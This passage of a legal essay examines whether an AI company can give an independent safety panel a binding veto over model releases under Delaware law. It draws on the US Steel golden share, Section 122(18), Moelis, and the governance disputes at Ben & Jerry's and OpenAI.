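The other items concern Japanese government money, the sourcing of raw materials, trade disputes and changes to the charter. Anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void" from the start.

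US Steel's charter names Donald Trump and requires his consent, or that of someone he designates, whenever he is president. S&P Global reported that the Treasury and Commerce departments decide at other times. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* contrasted this with ordinary golden shares, which governments hold through their institutions. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump stated that he held the golden share. He authorised an under secretary of commerce to act for him and used the share to elect a Commerce Department lawyer to the board.

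The government used its veto within months. According to the *Harvard Law Review* article *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, U.S. Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close the Granite City steelworks, the administration refused to allow it, and the company complied. U.S. Steel restarted one of the plant's furnaces in March 2026 and attributed the decision to customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2026), so the veto may not be the only reason the plant is still running.

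A Delaware company can therefore operate with an outsider's veto in its charter, and U.S. Steel complied when the government used its veto. That is useful practical evidence, but it settles little about Delaware law. The *Harvard Law Review* article relies on federal law to conclude that the golden share is on firm legal ground. Federal law lets the government impose and enforce conditions on foreign takeovers that threaten national security, but a private safety panel has no such law behind it. U.S. Steel also became a wholly owned subsidiary of Nippon Steel, which had accepted the veto as a condition of the deal, so there were no outside stockholders left with a reason to sue.

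The decisions are different too. Most items on U.S. Steel's list are easy to check, such as whether a plant has closed, and many require the company to continue what it already does until a fixed date. A safety veto would stop an AI company from doing something new. The panel would have to judge an uncertain danger each time, and the arrangement might have no end date.

One advantage of golden shares, according to the article, is that a company that needs consent can try to persuade the person who gives it, whereas a flat ban leaves nothing to discuss. An AI company could likewise answer the panel's objection by improving its safeguards and asking again.

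### A clause for the five panellists

In plain words, the AI company's charter clause might read:

> The company may not release a covered model if the Safety Panel objects in writing. A covered model is one that the company trained with more computing power than any model it has already released. The panel has thirty days to object after it receives the company's safety test results, and at least three of its five members must vote to object. If the panel does not object in time, the company may release the model. No member may be a director, officer, employee or stockholder of the company. When a member leaves, the others choose a replacement. The company may not use a merger, a subsidiary or an amendment of this charter to avoid this clause unless the panel agrees in writing.

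To add the clause, the company would follow Section 242 in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*. The directors would first recommend the wording, and then the holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting stock would have to vote for it. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against. If the holders of only 60% of the stock took part, the clause would need more than 83% of their votes. Including the clause at the beginning is much easier, because a majority of the directors can amend the charter without a stockholder vote until the company has received payment for any of its stock.

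The panel would not need to own a share to hold the veto, since neither Section 141(a) nor Section 102(d) mentions stockholding as a condition. But a share would help protect the veto from later amendment. Under Section 242, the holders of a class of stock get a separate vote on any amendment that would weaken that class's special rights. If the panel held the only safety share, the company could not remove the veto by amendment without the panel's consent.

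Without a share, the panel would have to rely on the last sentence of the clause. Section 242 gives the power to amend a charter to the board and the stockholders, and a court might doubt whether a charter can add a complete outsider to that process. U.S. Steel's charter requires the president's consent to amendments, but he also holds a share. The AI company would therefore be wise to issue a share, perhaps to a trust or nonprofit that the panellists run, and to adjust the clause's ban on stockholders accordingly.

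### What the clause cannot change

A charter cannot override some parts of Delaware law. The company must still have a board. The panel can block a release, but if it allows one, the directors must make their own decision and are responsible for it. If they knowingly broke a safety law, the panel's failure to object would not be a defence. The panel could not amend the charter by itself. A court could also refuse to enforce the veto on grounds of fairness, as in the AIM ImmunoTech case.

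The sample clause's wording could also cause trouble. It leaves unclear whether giving ten business customers early access counts as a release, and whether the company may use a blocked model in its own offices. A smaller model trained on dangerous material would escape review because the definition depends on computing power. Section 102(d) requires the charter to be clear about how the panel's decision takes effect, so the company could not safely solve these problems by letting the panel review anything it found worrying.

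No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a charter veto held by a safety body, or on the safety clause in OpenAI's charter. A cautious judge could limit Lehrman to tie-breaking directors and read the 2026 Moelis decision as covering only stockholders' rights. Section 141(a) makes both readings difficult, because it lets the charter give board powers to persons and does not specify who those persons must be. On the statute as written, supporters of a charter veto have the better argument, but a court would have to go further than any has so far to accept it.

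### Who would agree to serve?

The duties that Section 141(a) attaches to a board power may deter the people best suited to use the veto. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter free directors, and anyone else who exercises the board's powers under the charter, from paying damages for careless decisions. The legislature evidently expected that outsiders who held such powers could be liable, since they would otherwise have little need for this protection.

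With that protection in the charter, a panellist who misread the test results in good faith would not have to pay damages, but one who blocked a release because she owned shares in a competitor still might. The outcome is less clear for a panellist who blocked a release to protect hospitals, knowing that the delay would cost the company a great deal of money. If she had a director's duties, a stockholder could argue that she had been disloyal to the company by doing what it appointed her to do. Section 141(a) lets the charter decide to what "extent" the panel takes on the board's powers and duties, so careful drafting might narrow her duties, but no court has decided how far.

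The Delaware Code protects directors and members of board committees who rely on experts, but the provision does not mention outsiders who exercise the board's powers. The panellists also could not be sure, therefore, that they were protected, even though they would base almost every decision on test results that the company had supplied.

The other ways of drafting the veto might reduce the risk. If the charter only limits what the company may do, the panellists can argue that they are supplying a fact, not managing the company. If they act through a safety share, they can argue that they are voting as stockholders, who are generally free to vote as they like. Neither argument is certain to work. Delaware courts impose duties on stockholders who control a company, and unhappy investors could argue that whoever decides whether an AI developer may sell its main product controls the company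 in the way that matters most.

A virologist with a university job might be willing to advise the company but refuse a seat on these terms. The company could offer to insure the panellists and pay their legal costs, but they would then rely for protection on the same company whose releases they are meant to be able to block.

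## The case that a binding veto would backfire or change nothing

Some critics would object to a binding veto even if the AI company wrote it into its charter, found five qualified people willing to serve, and won every lawsuit over it. Some think that guardians with that much power can damage both a company and the cause they are supposed to protect. Others think the guardians would hardly ever say no. A Delaware judge could not strike down a veto merely because it was unwise, but the directors who propose it and the stockholders who vote on it have to decide whether it is worth having.

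### People who answer to nobody

Investors can sack a board that loses money, and a company can pay its managers in shares so that they care about profit. Nothing comparable works for a goal such as making AI benefit humanity, because it is too open-ended to tie a bonus to. Fried and Reiter (2026) build their argument on this difference in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They are concerned with "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override a company's investors for the sake of its mission and choose their own successors. The five panellists would fit that description, since under the sample charter clause the remaining members replace anyone who leaves.

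Many scholars infer that guardians with no incentive to fight will give way to people who have one. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they argue that the same lack of incentive also lets guardians go too far. Guardians may pursue their own cause or overestimate their strength, and the investors who lose money as a result cannot replace them. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. It fails when they hurt both the investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think double trouble has already happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

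### Unilever buys Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly by half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the whole company. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share power over the company with people it could not control.

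Unilever kept control of the subsidiary's money and operations, and it appointed the chief executive. But independent directors held nine of the eleven seats on the subsidiary's board. They elected one another, and Unilever could not remove them. The board had primary responsibility for the subsidiary's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it decided where its charitable donations went. It could also veto a licence or other use of the trademark, stopping the chief executive from going ahead, if a majority reasonably found it inconsistent with the essential integrity of the brand.

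Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont corporation, so the deal did not raise the doubts that Section 141(a) creates in Delaware. Vermont law lets the shareholders of a "close corporation" restrict the board's powers by agreement, or do without a board.

For about twenty years, the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 when the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open. Ben & Jerry's also released flavours supporting Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change.

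### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and the territories it occupies since the late 1980s. Around 2014, activists began pressing the independent directors to stop sales in the territories. In July 2021, when Anuradha Mittal chaired the board, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company described sales in the territories as inconsistent with its values.

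The two sides disagreed even about that announcement. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC that this was not its position. Fried and Reiter read Israeli law as barring a company from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, which would mean the company could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether. They also think the directors exceeded their powers. The 2000 agreements tied the board to the company's historical mission, which had to be "nonpartisan". The mission's listed priorities included sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk.

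At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of the shares. Zinger sued both companies, some of Unilever's investors sued it, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

At the time of the announcement, Zinger was a licensee with eighteen months of sales left. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand and the other rights he needed to stay in business. He now owned the Israeli business and could sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

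The board sued Unilever the following month. Unilever's merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's provided that a breach would cause "irreparable damages" and entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. But Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale for the time being because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported. A safety panel might want a similar promise from the AI company, but this case suggests that the panel could not count on a court to enforce it.

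The two sides settled in December 2022. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott* reports that sales continued across Israel and the West Bank. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping the farmers directly. Fried and Reiter count these sums among the costs of giving guardians power, because the directors had used their ability to cause trouble to get money for recipients they favoured.

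### After the spin-off

The settlement led to another lawsuit in November 2024, in which the board accused Unilever of blocking the donations, failing to pay the farmers and censoring the company's statements about Israel. The board later added a claim that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years of service and applied the limit retroactively, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. The former directors challenged the new rules in the existing lawsuit. In March 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that the company funds,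 won permission to join them, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026).

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant. *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported his finding that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quoted him acknowledging that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue. The directors may still contest the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments.

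Relations have not improved. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation in San Francisco, and Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct. Cohen said in June that Magnum was in the "process of destroying" the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026).

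### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from Microsoft and others, but the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, kept full control. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, had only a few minutes' notice. When an executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

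Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them unless he returned and the directors resigned. The board gave in on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and every remaining director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down.

Fried and Reiter think the directors nearly wiped out the investors and may well have made OpenAI less safe. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had opposed him left, and two senior researchers with a reputation for caution, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually founded competitors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quoted Fried as saying that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, though he was not accusing them of having done "the wrong thing".

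This reading is plausible but depends on some guesswork. The directors complained publicly about Altman's honesty. Press reports linked his dismissal to safety, but Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may simply have disliked him. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding his return, so it is hard to know how much the crisis contributed to their departures. The investors came close to disaster, but the company survived.

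### Amoral drift

The same five days also support the opposite criticism. OpenAI's directors controlled the company completely, yet they lost to a business partner, a group of investors and a workforce that owned part of the subsidiary.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that AI companies need so much cash that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". The *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) focuses on employees paid in stock, whom it calls "superstakeholders" because they will care more about profit than about the social mission. It concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, in a 2026 article on what they call the hybrid governance trap, add that directors appointed to serve the public interest usually have neither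 shareholder backing nor financial leverage, so their influence is "largely symbolic". Fried and Reiter treat all three as versions of the standard critique. They also cite Gad Weiss, who points out that venture capitalists pay start-ups in instalments and can press for less attention to safety before they pay the next one.

At the hypothetical AI company, this pressure might build slowly. An investor whose money the company needs for a data centre might ask how often the panel is likely to object. Engineers whose share value depends on the next release might complain that the panel does not understand the product. None of them could overrule the panel, but the company could give it less information or encourage it to fill a vacancy with someone unlikely to object. After a few years, the panel might never use the veto it still holds.

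Competition could defeat even a determined panel. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will rush to take up the profitable projects those companies abandon, and departing engineers may take the projects with them. In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed its policy for a similar reason. It had previously paused work on models that could be classified as dangerous, but announced it would stop doing so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. A veto on releases at a single company might therefore delay a danger by only a few months. The delay could still be worthwhile if hospitals used it to repair their networks.

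A binding veto addresses part of the drift argument. Public-interest directors in a minority have to win votes, whereas the panel only has to withhold its consent, which takes no shareholder backing. But having a veto does not make the panel willing to use it. The federal government used its veto at U.S. Steel within months, but it did not depend on the company for anything. The panellists would depend on the AI company for their test results, their legal costs and probably their fees.

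### A sample of three

Fried and Reiter chose their three companies by excluding others that look similar. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-minded controllers but no outside investors to harm. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but the trust and the foundation that control them also want profits, to fund a school and medical research. The exclusions are sensible, but they leave far too few cases to estimate how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good or bad for society.

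Unilever clearly lost money and management time to the Ben & Jerry's dispute, but nobody has separated the dispute's effect from that of the company's other problems. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever had also just published disappointing results, and the headline of the news story they cite for the fall in its shares blamed rising commodity prices. They also list the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, among the consequences, but the Reuters headline they cite for it mentioned a "debacle" over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. That investor had, however, urged Jope to end the boycott. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

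The directors lost over Israel, but they had spent two decades on other causes, and if their account of the Waterbury factory is right, they saved jobs that Unilever would have cut. The loss therefore does not by itself show that the mission failed. To judge the whole arrangement, one would need to know what Unilever would have done with Ben & Jerry's if it had owned the company outright from the start. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reached a more favourable verdict than Fried and Reiter. She found that the independent directors' control of the board had been "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission and had worked much better than contractual promises. She thought general veto rights offered little practical protection.

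She published that before Magnum's new bylaws left the board without independent directors, and her confidence in board control now looks too high. But the same events are also a problem for Fried and Reiter, because guardians who supposedly answered to nobody lost their seats within weeks of the spin-off. They reply, fairly, that the legality of the new rules is in dispute and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as though the directors could not be removed. The case gives some support to each criticism, because the directors were able to start an expensive fight but lacked the power to win it.

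Not all investors see the guardians as a burden, either. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), some Magnum shareholders have asked how the company will preserve the board's independence, because they fear the conflict will reduce the brand's value.

### A veto over releases only

The safety panel would have much less power than the directors of either company. It could not dismiss the chief executive, make announcements for the company or direct its donations. If the panel blocked a model, the company would keep selling its existing models and could ask for approval again later. Hundreds of engineers would probably not resign over a three-month delay, but they might if the panel blocked every model for two years. A narrow veto therefore seems less likely to cause a sudden crisis than a general power over a company's mission.

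A binding veto could still be very expensive. Fried and Reiter point out that safety questions probably arise in many AI projects, so the veto that OpenAI's safety committee holds under the company's 2025 restructuring might reach a wide range of decisions. The invented panel's veto covers fewer decisions, but the company's revenue depends on them.

Limiting what the panel may decide also does not limit its reasons for deciding. Ben & Jerry's directors used their power over trademark licences to take a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The sample charter clause would allow something similar, because it specifies which models the panel may review but lets three members object for any reason. They could block a model because the company had signed a contract with the army, or keep blocking it until the company funded research they favoured.

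The company could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons and allowing objections only on listed grounds, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the company could then go to court whenever it thought an objection fell outside the list, and a judge might end up deciding whether the model was dangerous. Or it could let a large majority of stockholders dismiss the panel, as Anthropic's stockholders can do with its trust. Fried and Reiter prefer this solution, but they accept that guardians who can be dismissed are more likely to give in.

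A narrow veto is also easier to get around. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to let a licence expire, and Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to the licensee. An AI company could similarly try to sell a model that its panel had blocked. The sample clause forbids the company from avoiding the veto through a merger or a subsidiary, but does not mention a sale to an unrelated buyer.

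## Can a contract give the veto to a body that owns no stock?

An AI company's directors can usually approve a contract themselves, whereas a charter amendment needs a stockholder vote, which they might lose. Supporters of a contractual veto see it as an ordinary business contract, like a supply deal or a loan. Sceptics think it changes who runs the company, whatever the parties call it.

### When a contract is only a contract

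In Moelis, Laster accepted that a lender may restrict a borrower's dividends, although dividends are the board's decision. But the same kind of restriction can be lawful in one contract and unlawful in another. In the 2024 BRP ruling, the Court of Chancery thought that the founders' right to approve large transactions could well be valid in a commercial agreement. It struck the right down because it was part of a governance agreement. (The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on other grounds in May 2026.)

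The kind of contract can therefore matter more than the wording of the veto. Laster drew on the older cases to list seven features that help a judge tell the two kinds apart. Each is a matter of degree, and none is essential. The last column of the table shows how they apply to an invented contract in which the AI company pays the panel a yearly fee to test its models and promises not to release any model the panel rejects.

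| Feature | Commercial contract | Governance arrangement | The panel's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The general power to make contracts | Often a specific section of the corporation statute | Commercial |
| Other party | A supplier, customer or service provider | An officer, director, stockholder or affiliate | Commercial |
| Main terms | What each side will supply or pay | How insiders may authorise the company to act | Governance, because the directors must wait for the panel |
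| Exchange | Easy to see | Hard to find | Mixed: the fee pays for tests, but not obviously for a veto |
| Purpose of the restrictions | To protect the bargain | The restrictions are the bargain | Governance |
| Usual remedy | Damages | A court order | Governance, because the panel loses no money if the company releases the model |
| Length | Limited, or easy to end | Long, and hard to end | Depends on the drafting |

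The contract is part commercial agreement and part governance arrangement. The company could make it look more commercial by limiting it to three years, letting either side cancel on ninety days' notice, and setting the damages for a breach in advance. But each of these changes weakens the veto. For example, the company could give notice, wait ninety days, and then release the model.

One Delaware judge would have dropped this distinction. In *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), a company had promised the buyer of a large block of its shares that it would issue no new stock for five years without the buyer's consent. The Court of Chancery compared this promise to a five-year exclusive contract to buy energy. The court reasoned that a board signing such a contract uses its authority rather than giving it up. If directors sign a bad contract for selfish reasons, a judge can address that by enforcing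 their fiduciary duties.

Laster replied that Sample "stands alone", and that the Delaware Supreme Court had struck down promises in Quickturn and CA because they exceeded the board's power. He was right about the precedents, but the legislature soon adopted something close to the Sample view for contracts with stockholders.

### Section 122(18), clause by clause

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* became law on 17 July 2024, less than five months after Laster's ruling. It added Section 122(18) to the list of powers that every Delaware corporation has.

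The new power applies "notwithstanding" Section 141(a), so a challenger can no longer defeat a qualifying contract by arguing that it takes too much judgment away from the directors.

To qualify, the contract must be with "one or more current or prospective stockholders", or with beneficial owners, such as people who hold shares through a broker. They must also be contracting as stockholders or beneficial owners ("in its or their capacity as such"). A chip supplier that owns some shares is presumably not acting as a stockholder when it sells chips.

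The company must receive something in return, and the board decides the minimum. This need not be money, because the statute also counts persuading a stockholder to do something or to refrain from it. According to Zeberkiewicz, the board need not name a figure, as long as it approves a contract that clearly gives the company some benefit. The Delaware General Assembly wrote in its synopsis that the new section would not have made Quickturn's poison pill or the bylaw in CA valid, because the company received nothing in exchange for either. A bylaw that gave the safety panel a veto would have the same problem.

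In exchange, the company may promise to take or avoid particular actions. It may also agree to get "the approval or consent of one or more persons or bodies" before it acts. Under the act, these "may include" the board, directors and stockholders, but are not limited to them. On a plain reading, the company must sign the contract with a stockholder, but the body whose approval it needs can be a complete outsider.

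A contract term is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter, or if it would be unlawful in the charter. The second rule has one exception, for clauses about where to bring a lawsuit. If a court decided that a charter may not give an outsider a veto over releases, a contractual veto would therefore fail too.

This condition could have left the whole section without effect, because the statute and many charters say that the board manages the company, and any veto might seem to conflict with that. The act therefore adds that a restriction is not unlawful merely because a provision authorises the board to take the restricted action. A charter that repeats the opening words of Section 141(a) does not stop the company from agreeing to a veto.

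The section lets a contract bind the company but not its directors personally. According to the synopsis, contracts that make directors parties, or penalise them for how they act, remain subject to the older cases, including Abercrombie. The panel's contract should therefore bar the company from releasing any model the panel rejects, rather than require the directors to vote against its release.

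The same act amended Section 122(5), on officers and agents, to confirm that Section 141(a) still limits the authority a company can give them. A panel that could order engineers to switch off a model might count as the company's agent, though this is less likely if the panel can only refuse consent.

### The dispute over the bill

Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but it was unusually controversial. *Delaware Legislature Adopts Controversial DGCL Amendments* (Smith and Pfingsten) describes a letter in which more than fifty law professors warned that boards could "unilaterally contract away their powers without any shareholder input". The professors also objected that companies and investors could send disputes about directors' loyalty to private arbitrators, who might not apply Delaware law. Other critics thought the legislature should have waited for the Delaware Supreme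 Court to review the Moelis ruling, and some feared the bill would provoke federal regulation.

The bill's supporters included the chair of the Delaware bar association's corporate law council and a committee of the New York City Bar Association. They argued that the Court of Chancery had cast doubt on agreements that companies and their investors had used for years. The New York committee urged legislators to end the "disruptive uncertainty".

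Waiting would probably not have produced an answer, since the Supreme Court eventually decided only that the stockholder in Moelis had sued too late. But the professors' main objection was accurate, because Section 122(18) does not require a stockholder vote. The section also applies whatever the veto's purpose. An AI company's board could use it to give a safety panel a veto over releases, or to promise an investor that the company would not delay a release or spend more on safety testing without the investor's consent.

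### Contracts signed before August 2024

Law firms disagree on whether the section covers older agreements. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* describes it as retroactive, and Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Applies Moelis Amendment to Enforce Forum Selection in Stockholder Employment Agreement* (2026) says the amendments generally apply to existing agreements. But Hoggatt and colleagues wrote that the amendments were not retroactive.

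Section 6 of the act explains the disagreement. The amendments took effect on 1 August 2024 and apply to all contracts made by a corporation, regardless of when it made them. However, they do not affect any lawsuit "completed or pending on or before such date". Moelis & Company could not rely on them because the stockholder had sued in 2023.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery applied both halves of this rule within nine days in the summer of 2026. In *Mayya v. Lee* (2026), minority stockholders of Alphonso, a television-advertising company controlled by the electronics maker LG, had sued in March 2023. LG and the other defendants wanted to move the claims to arbitration under the agreements governing LG's investment. A different stockholder had taken over the lawsuit in 2026, but it was still the one filed in 2023, so Cook applied the old law and kept the claims in court.

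The other case concerned Iridium Industries, whose two founders had signed a stockholder agreement. The company sued one of them in December 2025, and he asked for arbitration. Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* (2026) reports that Cook applied Section 122(18) to the agreement even though it dated from 1998. An AI company that gave an investor a safety veto in 2023 can therefore rely on the section too, unless a lawsuit over the veto was already under way when the law took effect.

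### The duties that remain

Section 122(18) protects a contract only from the argument that Section 141(a) gave the board no power to agree to it. According to the Delaware General Assembly, the section does not relieve anyone of fiduciary duties. Directors owe those duties when they decide to sign the contract and when they decide whether to keep or break it. A court can still set the contract aside if the other party knowingly helped the directors breach their duties. Even a claim for damages may fail if making or performing the contract was itself a breach of those duties.

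Directors who took independent advice and agreed to the panel's veto in good faith would face little legal risk for signing. If hospitals later urgently needed a model the panel had blocked, the company could still argue that its directors' duties prevent them from honoring the veto. The synopsis lists QVC among the cases that the new section does not change, so a court would at least consider the argument.

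A court might be unsympathetic, however, to directors who argue that a contract cannot restrain them. At Iridium, stockholders had elected two new directors who disagreed with the surviving founder. When those directors sued him on the company's behalf, they argued that the 1998 agreement could not restrain them. In *Special Committee of Iridium Industries, Inc. v. Sassouni*, Cook (2026) answered that directors who use the company's powers are subject to its contracts. He quoted an earlier remark that directors' duties do not give them "Houdini-like powers" to escape valid contracts.

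This helps the panel with the problem Quickturn created, because Cook held a new board majority to a promise it had never made. But the promise at Iridium concerned only who would hear a dispute, and a judge might be less willing to hold new directors to a promise that stopped them from selling the company's main product.

### Three versions of the panel's contract

Suppose the five panellists form a small nonprofit, so that a single body can sign contracts and own property. The company could then arrange the veto in several ways.

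In the simplest version, the company signs a service contract with the nonprofit, which owns no stock. Section 122(18) does not apply, so the company would have to rely on Section 122(13), its general power to make contracts. The company's lawyers would point out that, according to the synopsis, companies may "continue to rely" on that power to make the same types of promise to people who are not contracting as stockholders.

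That sentence preserves whatever power companies already had but does not enlarge it. Unlike Section 122(18), Section 122(13) does not override Section 141(a). Neither does Section 122(11), which lets a company join with others in an undertaking even if this involves "sharing or delegation of control". A court could therefore still find that the contract is a governance arrangement that takes too much judgment away from the board.

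Section 141(a) would not be an obstacle if the panel's contract were plainly commercial, and Section 122(18) would protect the contract if it were plainly a governance agreement with a stockholder. But the contract resembles a governance agreement with somebody who is not a stockholder, so it may get neither kind of protection. This is odd as policy, because it favours a veto for an investor with money at stake over one for a disinterested expert. But the legislature was repairing the agreements that companies make with their investors, and it does not seem to have had safety panels in mind.

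In the second version, the nonprofit *buys one share* after signing the service contract. This makes it a current stockholder, and the statute sets no minimum holding. The company still has to show that the nonprofit made the contract in its capacity as a stockholder, which is difficult if the nonprofit owned no stock when it signed and had no plan to buy any. The parties should at least sign a new contract after the purchase.

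The best guide to what "capacity" means is a ruling about Joe Kiani, who founded Masimo and ran it until 2024. His employment agreement entitled him to $35 million and 2.7 million share units in certain circumstances, including some changes in board membership. It also required disputes to go to a California court. After stockholders voted him off the board, Masimo sued him in Delaware and argued that he had signed the agreement as an employee, so Section 122(18) did not apply.

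Cook (2026), in *Masimo Corporation v. Kiani*, ruled for Kiani. The agreement's title was not decisive, and a person can contract as an employee and a stockholder at once. Kiani had acted partly as the company's controller, because the agreement strongly influenced who sat on the board, and partly as a prospective stockholder, because it promised him shares. Cook used Laster's seven features, which had previously counted against such agreements, to find that this was the sort of governance agreement the new section covers.

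The nonprofit could use some of this reasoning. Its contract also restricts what the company may do, and if the company paid part of the fee in shares, the nonprofit would be a prospective stockholder when it signed. But Kiani was a large stockholder, and Masimo had repeatedly described his agreement as a way to keep him in control. A testing contract with the holder of one share doesn't naturally fit that description. Cook also declined to fully define "capacity" and limited his ruling to the clause about where to sue.

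A judge might dismiss the single share as a trick, although Delaware law is fairly tolerant of such formalities. As Laster noted in Moelis, the statute may forbid a company to reach a goal one way but allow it to reach the same goal another way. The one-share contract is therefore stronger than the plain service contract, but a careful lawyer would not want to depend on it.

The third version is a *contract with an existing stockholder* that names the panel as the approving body. Suppose an investment fund that already owns shares agrees to buy $500 million of new stock. In return, the company promises the fund that it will not release a covered model without the panel's consent. The fund is clearly contracting as a stockholder, and the company receives an obvious benefit. The statute allows the consent of "persons or bodies" without requiring them to own shares, so the panellists can remain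 independent of the company's share price.

This is the safest of the three because it fits the words of the statute most closely. The company should still sign a separate service contract to cover the panel's fees and its access to test results. It should not put the veto only in that contract, because Section 122(18) would not protect it there.

The main weakness is that the company makes its promise to the fund. The panel decides whether to consent, but the fund and the company could agree to change or cancel the contract, perhaps because the fund wants the profits from a model the panel has blocked. The law is also not completely settled. Cook's three rulings in 2026 concerned where disputes should be heard, and none tested a veto held by someone outside the company. A charter provision remains safer, because a contract under Section 122(18) is valid only if its terms could lawfully appear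 in the charter.

### What companies have promised outsiders so far

The best-known promise by a technology company to obey an outside panel is the one Facebook, now Meta, made to its Oversight Board. In 2019 the company published a charter for the board, which is separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. In the board's charter, Facebook promised to carry out the board's decisions on whether particular posts should stay up, unless doing so could break the law. The board's wider policy recommendations are only advice. Facebook paid an initial $130 million into a trust that funds the board, so that the company would not pay the members directly.

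The Oversight Board shows that a large company can accept binding decisions from outsiders and fund their work through a separate trust. But each decision concerns a small part of Meta's business, and Meta keeps control of its general rules. This makes the arrangement much easier to defend under Seitz's test than a veto over an AI company's main product. An AI company could copy the trust to protect its panel's funding, but a trust that only pays the bills would not make the panel's veto legally stronger.

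Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to give a panel of independent experts the narrower task of verifying any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if those rights had not already expired in 2030.

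Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company at the time, so the arrangement resembled the third version of the safety panel's contract, in which a company makes a promise to a stockholder and an outside body makes the decision. But the experts could not stop OpenAI from releasing anything. Their job was closer to that of the engineers who valued the oil reserves in the Getty case. The expert panel also seems to have lost its purpose, because under new terms the two companies announced in April 2026, the revenue payments continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

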